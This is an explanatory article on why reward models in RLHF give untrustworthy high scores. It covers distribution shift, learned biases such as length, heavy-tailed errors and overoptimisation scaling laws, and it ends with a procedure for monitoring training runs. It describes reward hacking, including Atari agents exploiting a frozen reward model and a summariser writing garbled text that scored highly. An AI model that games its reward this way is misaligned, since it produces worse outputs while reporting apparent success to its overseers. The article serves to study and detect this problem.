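# Detecting untrustworthy high scores from reward models

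## What a reward model learns and what a policy does with it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would choose. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score higher. In mathematics and programming, a fixed rule can often check an answer and supply the reward. Most tasks have no such rule, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that this is why learned reward models remain necessary.

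The score is a prediction of human judgement, so it can be wrong. A response may score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Their starting policy was a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They collected summaries from this model and a few other sources, including later policies and the human-written references, and hired labellers to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. The resulting dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

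OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied the same steps to general instructions from customers. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most comparisons were between responses from supervised policies, and only some involved policies already optimised against a reward model. The comparisons therefore mostly cover the kind of text that the starting policy writes.

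To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the loss

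$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one that the labeller passed over. With scores of 2 and 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. In the second case the update pushes the two scores towards each other and, with enough such labels, past each other.

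The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give a probability of 0.73, as does any other pair one point apart, so the absolute level is arbitrary and developers have to set it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that any term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry probability, so the arbitrary part can even vary from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 6 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Using one network for every prompt probably keeps the levels roughly similar, but the loss does not enforce this. It is safest to read a "high" score as high relative to other responses to the same prompt.

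### From scores to a policy

In the next step developers train the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

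where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the responses that $\pi$ writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely $\pi$ is to write them than $\pi_0$ was. Its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those that the reward model saw in training.

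The objective has a known solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their point of departure:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is about 22,000 times what it was under the starting policy. The increase is the same whether the extra point comes from an error or from quality.

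Developers can also use the scores without training the policy further. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they draw $n$ responses to a prompt from the policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Even though the policy is unchanged, if one of sixteen responses has a score that is two points too high, there is a good chance they will keep it.

### The frozen Atari reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem in a setting where true quality is easy to measure. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. An annotator compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the fullest version of the experiment, they collected 6,800 labels, most of them while the agent was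 still training, and kept updating the reward model as the labels came in.

They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than the agent that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model ought to make the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the return according to the reward model rose while the actual game score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprinted the curves as its example of an agent gaming a reward model.

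*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that has to cross a ladder to reach a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Both behaviours come close to something that earns points, and the reward model gave high rewards for getting close. Careless annotators are an unlikely explanation, since a program that read the true game score did the labelling in most of these experiments. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to the timing of the learned rewards, which tracked the game score fairly well over long stretches but only coarsely over short ones, so an agent could exploit them.

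Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Language model training often resembles the frozen case. Developers can collect new labels on the latest policy's responses, as the InstructGPT team did to some extent, but the reward model stays fixed between rounds.

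The collapse does not happen every time. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the policy kept training against a reward model frozen after an initial phase. In one run, the predicted return rose far above anything the policy could truly achieve, and true performance collapsed. This did not happen in the other runs, so the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

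### Two kinds of false high score

A reward model can give a bad response a high score because the response is unlike anything in its training comparisons. Leike and colleagues observe that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, and optimisation moves the policy's responses away from those inputs. The gap between the responses labellers compared and the responses the reward model now has to score is called distribution shift. An out-of-distribution response is one of a kind that is rare or absent in the comparisons.

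Stiennon and colleagues optimised a policy very hard against one of their smaller reward models and published some of the resulting summaries. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy produced "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and pleas for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend used nearly the same phrases, misspellings included. The labellers had presumably never seen text like this and so had never rejected it, which made the reward model's score for it an extrapolation.

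More comparisons from the starting policy would not entirely fix this, because a single score per response cannot represent every pattern of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot match people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy generated the responses that people compared. A reward model that fits the starting policy's responses as well as possible may therefore fit a later policy's responses less well.

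A reward model can also give a falsely high score to an ordinary response because of a bias it learned from its training comparisons. The best-known example is a bias toward length. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those figures were only 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Longer summaries usually cover more of the post, so length and quality probably went together in the training comparisons, and the reward model learned to reward length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines length and four other biases: structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

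In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang (2026) tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began. The usual account, that labellers reward agreement and the policy learns this preference through the reward model, may therefore not fully explain sycophancy. Yang studied policies, so the results leave open whether reward models overrate agreement, but they do show that a flattering response is not proof of a faulty reward model. If a reward model does favour flattery, best-of-n sampling can select flattering responses from the start, because the starting policy already writes them.

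The two causes can occur together. In the Atari games, the reward model scored a few frames at a time. Frames of an agent on a ladder were probably familiar from training, but an agent that never left the ladder was new. A check for unfamiliar frames might well have flagged nothing.

Statisticians draw a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant data and shrinks with more, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels and remains however many labels one collects. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, applies both terms to reward models. The aleatoric part is large. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, so much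 of the apparent error in such a model is disagreement between people.

An ordinary reward model doesn't report either kind of uncertainty. If it gives two responses equal scores, people may be evenly split between them, or the training comparisons may contain nothing similar to either. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes standard reward models for giving a point prediction and ignoring the epistemic uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. The labels also omit how strong each preference is. Hahami and colleagues point out that a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence enter the Bradley-Terry loss as the same label.

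Epistemic uncertainty is the natural warning sign for an out-of-distribution response, but a poor one for a learned bias. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons in which the longer answer won has ample data and consistent labels, so its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can both be low even when its score is wrong. Training several reward models on the same comparisons and checking whether they disagree may not help either, because they can all learn the same bias.

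Whoever runs the training has to decide which high scores to trust, which to check and which to discard. Trusting a false score teaches the policy to produce more responses like the one that earned it. Checking takes people's time, and the comparisons for the summarisation work alone took thousands of labeller hours. Discarding every unfamiliar response that scores well would be easy, but it would also throw out real improvements. Leike and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A reward model trained on ordinary human play would have had little basis for scoring that move, and a rule against unfamiliar responses would have discarded it.

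## Why optimisation seeks out the reward model's errors

If a reward model scores unfamiliar responses less accurately than familiar ones, it can give them most of its highest scores without favouring them on average. When a developer or a training algorithm selects the highest-scoring responses, it keeps those with large upward errors and discards those with equally large downward errors. The selected responses therefore come disproportionately from wherever the errors are largest.

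### A worked example

Suppose 99% of a policy's responses are familiar to the reward model and 1% are unfamiliar. Each response gets a proxy score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Among familiar responses, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Unfamiliar responses are worse on average, with a mean quality of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and their error has a standard deviation of 3. In both groups the error averages zero and is independent of quality, so the reward model underrates unfamiliar responses as often as it overrates them.

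The variances of independent quantities add. Familiar scores therefore have mean 0 and variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, which is a standard deviation of 1.12. Unfamiliar scores have mean −1 and variance $1 + 9 = 10$, a standard deviation of 3.16. A score of 4 lies $4/1.12 = 3.58$ standard deviations above the familiar mean, and a familiar response exceeds it with probability 0.000173. The same score lies only $5/3.16 = 1.58$ standard deviations above the unfamiliar mean, and an unfamiliar response exceeds it with probability 0.0569. Weighting each probability by the size of its group gives the unfamiliar share of all scores above 4:

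$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.0569}{0.01 \times 0.0569 + 0.99 \times 0.000173} = \frac{0.000569}{0.000741} \approx 77\%$$

To find how good such responses are, take the group's mean quality and add a fraction of the distance between the score and the group's mean score. The fraction is the part of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,(u - \mu)$$

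For a familiar response with a score of exactly 4, this gives $0 + \frac{1}{1.25} \times 4 = 3.2$. For an unfamiliar response with the same score, it gives $-1 + \frac{1}{10} \times 5 = -0.5$. The unfamiliar response scored five points above its group's mean, and on average 4.5 of those points are error.

The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. Keeping only the top fraction $p$ of a policy's responses gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is $\ln(1/p)$ nats, so the second column also measures how strong the selection is.

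| Keep scores above | Responses kept | KL divergence (nats) | Unfamiliar share | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 0.8% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 in 26 | 3.3 | 4% | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1 in 216 | 5.4 | 22% | 1.98 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,350 | 7.2 | 77% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,400 | 8.1 | 99% | −0.22 |

Selecting responses by score improves their quality up to a threshold of about 3. Above that, it mostly selects for the reward model's errors, and at a threshold of 5 the remaining responses are worse on average than a random draw from the policy, whose mean quality is −0.01. This happens because the errors are more widely spread on unfamiliar responses. If the spread were the same as on familiar ones, unfamiliar responses would make up about 0.02% of the scores above 4.

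The 77% covers all responses scoring above 4, including those with scores of 6 or 8, which almost no familiar response reaches. A response that scores exactly 4 is still more likely to be familiar, by 62% to 38%. Its estimated quality is 3.2 if it is familiar and −0.5 if it is unfamiliar, and we cannot tell which it is from the score alone.

### Errors that more data would not remove

In practice, the reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses for more than one reason. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes one that would persist even with unlimited comparisons.

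Developers choose the reward model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss on comparisons of the starting policy's responses. Call that expected loss $\mathcal{L}_0(\theta)$. They then use the reward model to score responses from the current policy $\pi$, on which the expected loss is $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$. With unlimited comparisons, training would find $\theta_0$, the weights that minimise $\mathcal{L}_0$. The current policy needs $\theta_\pi$, the weights that minimise $\mathcal{L}_\pi$. By definition,

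$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_0) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi)$$

At the start of training the two policies are the same, so the two sides are equal. Once the policy has moved, the left side can be larger, and more comparisons from the starting policy will not close the gap, because they only bring the weights closer to $\theta_0$. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and no setting of the weights reproduces that relation exactly.

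A simple example shows why misspecification matters. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only represent a straight line. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and in that range longer is better, so the fitted line slopes upwards. A million more comparisons in that range would make the estimated slope more precise, but it would still be positive. A policy optimised against this reward model will write 300 words, then 400. A line fitted to answers of 250 to 350 words would slope downwards, but the dataset contains no comparisons between answers that long.

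Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a one-step task with two-dimensional actions and a bumpy true reward. Their reward model was a network with one hidden layer of four units. It ranked pairs of actions from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The policy's true reward rose and then declined.

Four units are too few to represent the bumps, so misspecification is built into the test. A reward model made from a large language model has far more capacity and may come much closer to people's preferences. But no network that outputs a single score per response can reproduce cyclic preferences, whatever its capacity. The inequality gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. The gap between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\pi$ could be anywhere from negligible to disastrous, depending on the policy, so developers have to measure it.

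### Errors from too few comparisons

A reward model that could represent people's preferences perfectly can still learn them wrongly from a finite dataset. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response one point worse than its rival wins 27% of the time. These chance wins average out if the dataset contains a thousand comparisons with that kind of response, but if it contains only one, there is a 27% chance that it favours the worse response.

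Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved this in *Sail into the Headwind* for constructed cases with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1, where the comparisons cover the best response well and a poor one hardly at all. In these cases, several standard methods have at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose true reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. The methods include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the proof does not carry over directly to RLHF with a learned score. The mechanism is the same, however, because one lucky win makes a barely covered response look good and the policy shifts towards it.

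The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. In Rashidinejad and Tian's setting, the compared responses need not come from the starting policy, and developers often use preference datasets built from other models' responses. The penalty then keeps the policy close to the starting policy, whose responses the comparisons may hardly cover. The reward model's accuracy depends on how close the policy stays to the data, which the penalty does not measure.

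More data reduces this kind of error. In Ackermann and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the excess loss due to a finite sample shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many would halve it. If the reward model could represent the true preferences and were trained on enough comparisons, covering every kind of response the policy might write, distribution shift would do no harm. The same weights would be best for the starting policy and every later one.

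### Coverage

Whether the comparisons include the responses that the current policy writes is a question of coverage. Its basic measure is the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the same response:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

A ratio of 100 means that the current policy writes a response 100 times as often as the starting policy did. If the starting policy never wrote it, the ratio is infinite and the comparisons contain no direct evidence about it. Language models give every sequence of tokens (the word fragments they write) some positive probability, so coverage is formally always complete. But the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory). Small increases per token also compound quickly. If the current policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10%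 more likely than the starting policy did, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely.

Ackermann and colleagues use the ratio to reweight the old comparisons when they retrain a reward model for the current policy. Their error bound for the reweighted fit is proportional to the largest weight on any comparison. If that weight grows tenfold, they need about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

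For the ideal KL-penalised policy, the ratio is $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a constant for each prompt. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this an exponential tilting of the starting policy. The scores therefore determine the shift, so of two equally good responses, the one that the reward model overrates more gets the larger ratio. An ordinary change in the data, such as a new group of users with different questions, has no such tendency to favour the reward model's mistakes.

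The prompts can shift too. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the total mismatch by the product of two factors, one for the prompts and one for the policy. A modest mismatch in each can combine into a large one.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) addresses this practice. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, the paper shows that a reward model with a small training error can, under distribution shift, lead to a policy with large regret, which is the gap in true reward between that policy and the best one. The analysis assumes a known bound on the reward model's average error, which most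 developers don't have.

In the worked example, the root-mean-square error over all responses is $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.25 + 0.01 \times 9} = 0.58$, barely above the 0.5 for familiar responses alone. Only about 2% of random pairs would include an unfamiliar response, so the problem would barely affect the results of a held-out test. Yet responses selected for scoring above 5 are still worse than average.

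A penalty on movement may not help either, as a more extreme case shows. Suppose the reward model is perfect except for one type of response, which the starting policy writes once in 10,000 times and which the reward model overrates by 10 points. Its root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses is 0.1. A policy that writes only this type has moved $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats from the starting policy. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 points, which is much less than the 10 points gained from the error.

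Tang and colleagues give a general limit. Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error and let $C$ be the square root of the average of $w^2$, where $w$ now compares the policy's prompts and responses with those used to train the reward model. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; C \,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}$$

The left side is the average error in the scores of the policy's own responses. The right side is the root-mean-square error in training multiplied by $C$, which equals 1 when the policy's responses have the same distribution as those in training and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare there. For a policy that keeps only scores above 4 in the worked example, $C$ is $\sqrt{1{,}350}$, or about 37, which gives a limit of about 21 points, while the actual overestimate is 4.6 points.

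The limit is loose, but it holds however the errors are arranged. It is nearly exact when the responses with the largest ratios also have the largest errors in one direction, and optimisation pushes towards that arrangement. The proof assumes that $C$ is finite and uses the error against true quality, which, as Tang and colleagues note, pairwise labels do not normally reveal. The inequality therefore helps explain why held-out accuracy is weak evidence about an optimised policy, but a developer cannot use it to certify that a particular policy is safe to trust.

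By the same reasoning, Fluri and colleagues' result that a small error *can* lead to large regret does not imply that it usually will. The optimised policy may be very good if the reward model's errors are underestimates, or if the policy never produces the responses that the reward model overrates.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The overrated response in the extreme case was rare, and the penalty was still too small to deter the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked under what conditions a KL penalty does protect true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also treat the score as the sum of quality and error, $U = V + X$, and their answer depends on how fast the probability of very large errors falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the fall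 is slower than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget. One such policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time but occasionally produces a response whose score has an enormous error.

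Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so errors above 100 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses gains about 1.5 points of average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting policy. A policy that instead produces errors above 10,000 once in ten thousand responses gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 100 once in a hundred responses would gain about one point and require a divergence of about 50 nats. When errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, the average score can grow without limit while true quality stays at the starting policy's level.

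Their positive result is that, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the ideal policy's expected quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Since $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$ and the error is independent of quality, the error factor $e^{X/\beta}$ has the same average at every level of quality. The policy therefore favours good responses as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. The argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is then infinite.

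Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. In the worked example all the errors are normal, and so light-tailed, but the unfamiliar responses have both larger errors and lower quality. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal KL-penalised policy has an average score of 3.0 and an average quality of 0.77. Lowering $\beta$ to $2/3$ raises the score to 13.7 and lowers the quality to 0.52. Quality recovers to 1.0 at $\beta = 0.5$, and the theorem's conclusion does hold here in the limit, but at that $\beta$ the policy is already about 25 nats from the reference policy and the average score is 19. Quality can therefore fall over the whole range in which anyone would train, even when the theorem's guarantee about the limit holds.

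Kwa and colleagues give a case in which quality remains poor even as the score threshold rises without bound. Quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 for mediocre responses, defined as those with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because a response near the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, raising the threshold eventually stops improving quality.

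The evidence on tails is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normal. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, though it was unclear whether its scores for random tokens were. The researchers also searched for the token sequences that would get the highest scores from Starling. A chat model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its original distribution and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

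These tests measured scores, and a light-tailed score does not strictly prove a light-tailed error, although a heavy-tailed error would be unusual in that case. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs and so a highest score, which means its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. They can still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that a policy can reach, which is what matters in practice, but the tests found little sign of this in these two models.

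Other theoretical work also emphasises tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and find that, when goal and discrepancy are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. That is hard to reconcile with the mediocre-response case above, and whether dependence changes the effect probably varies with the kinds of dependence allowed. The worked example suggests that dependence matters a good deal in practice.

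In experiments with learned reward models, true quality falls under heavy optimisation, which should not happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues also think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality. They leave open the possibility that better searches would find heavy tails, or that the reward models in those experiments had them.

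The heavy-tailed theorem is also limited, because it proves that bad policies with high scores and a tiny KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, perhaps with some gain in quality. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. With the divergence limited in this way, a policy can make room for more extreme exploits by giving up quality elsewhere. Capping the score would rule out the unlimited version of the problem but can distort goals whose true values are heavy-tailed, such as trading profits.

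### Biases inside the training distribution

Some false high scores come from biases in the training comparisons, such as the bias toward length, and distribution shift doesn't explain these. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned during its own training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Apologies are common in chatbot answers, so this may well be a bias learned from familiar text, although the example alone doesn't prove it.

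Selection exploits these biases in the same way, even when the responses are familiar. Suppose the scoring error for the familiar responses in the worked example is entirely a bonus for length, worth 0.5 points for each standard deviation of extra length. A response that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 3.2 and an expected length bonus of 0.8, so we would expect it to be 1.6 standard deviations longer than average.

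If the policy writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, the bias also becomes a problem of distribution shift. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers can then help, as they did in the Atari games, but they help less if the annotators share the bias. In Ackermann and colleagues' argument, the best reward model, $\theta_\pi$, is the one that best predicts people's choices on the current policy's responses. If people choose an apologetic answer over a more accurate one, even a reward model with unlimited data and full coverage will learn that preference.

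## Measuring when the score stops tracking quality

The proxy score doesn't show when the reward model stops ranking the policy's responses well. To find that point, developers have to measure quality a second way and compare the two measurements as training proceeds.

### Monitoring a run

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of prompts that the policy will not train on. Score the starting policy's responses to them with the reward model and with an independent judge, such as a larger reward model trained on different comparisons.
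2. During training, log the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the starting policy. To estimate the divergence, take responses that the current policy wrote, add up the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the tokens of each response, and average over responses.
3. At each saved checkpoint, generate new responses to the fixed prompts and score them with both the reward model and the judge.
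4. At a few checkpoints, have people compare a random sample of these responses with the starting policy's responses, without telling them which is which.
5. Plot all the results against the KL divergence and look for the point where they part.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the pattern to look for, in which the reward model's score keeps improving while held-out evaluations or human judgements get worse. These measures usually have different scales, so it helps to normalize each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated on the starting policy's responses.

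Some gap between the curves is normal from the beginning, because selecting responses by a score also selects for errors in that score. Sun and van der Schaar treat the gap as the degree of overoptimisation, but a policy can still be improving when the gap is wide. It is more serious when the judge's curve flattens or falls while the proxy score still rises.

Human comparisons are the best check on the judge, but they are noisy. Suppose people prefer the trained policy's response 60% of the time at one checkpoint and 55% at a later one. A developer would need about 750 comparisons at each checkpoint for that difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and even then the test would miss a real five-point decline half the time. Most developers will therefore use the automatic judge to trace the curve and human comparisons to check a few points on it.

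### The gold-reward experiment

Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human labellers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold score, as the true measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised a policy against each proxy, they tracked its gold score without needing human labels.

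The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused the design, explains that people's preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and that the difference in size imitates this.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score rose at first and later fell. They fitted its gain over the starting policy as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence, with one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

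$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Their values depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the data well, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not hold for very small divergences. Neither formula fitted the proxy score satisfactorily.

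Larger reward models did better. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

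A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

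Because the proxies learn from the gold model's labels, the experiment captures only how a proxy differs from its labeller. It leaves out the error that arises when human labellers' choices differ from what people actually want. If labellers prefer answers that merely look correct, true quality may peak earlier than the gold reward does.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves the policy

For best-of-n sampling a developer can calculate the divergence from n alone. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score lower. A random response has a uniformly distributed rank, and the best of n has the density $n u^{n-1}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting integral:

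$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. With illustrative coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, Gao and colleagues' curve gives a gain of $d - 0.2d^2$. The gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, where the KL divergence is $d^2 = 6.25$ nats and n is about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
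|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, sixteen samples give 79% of the largest possible gain, and going far past the peak uses more computation but reduces the gain only slightly. The peak comes much earlier with a worse reward model. If $\beta$ is 0.4, it falls at 1.56 nats, or n = 12, so best-of-16 is already past it.

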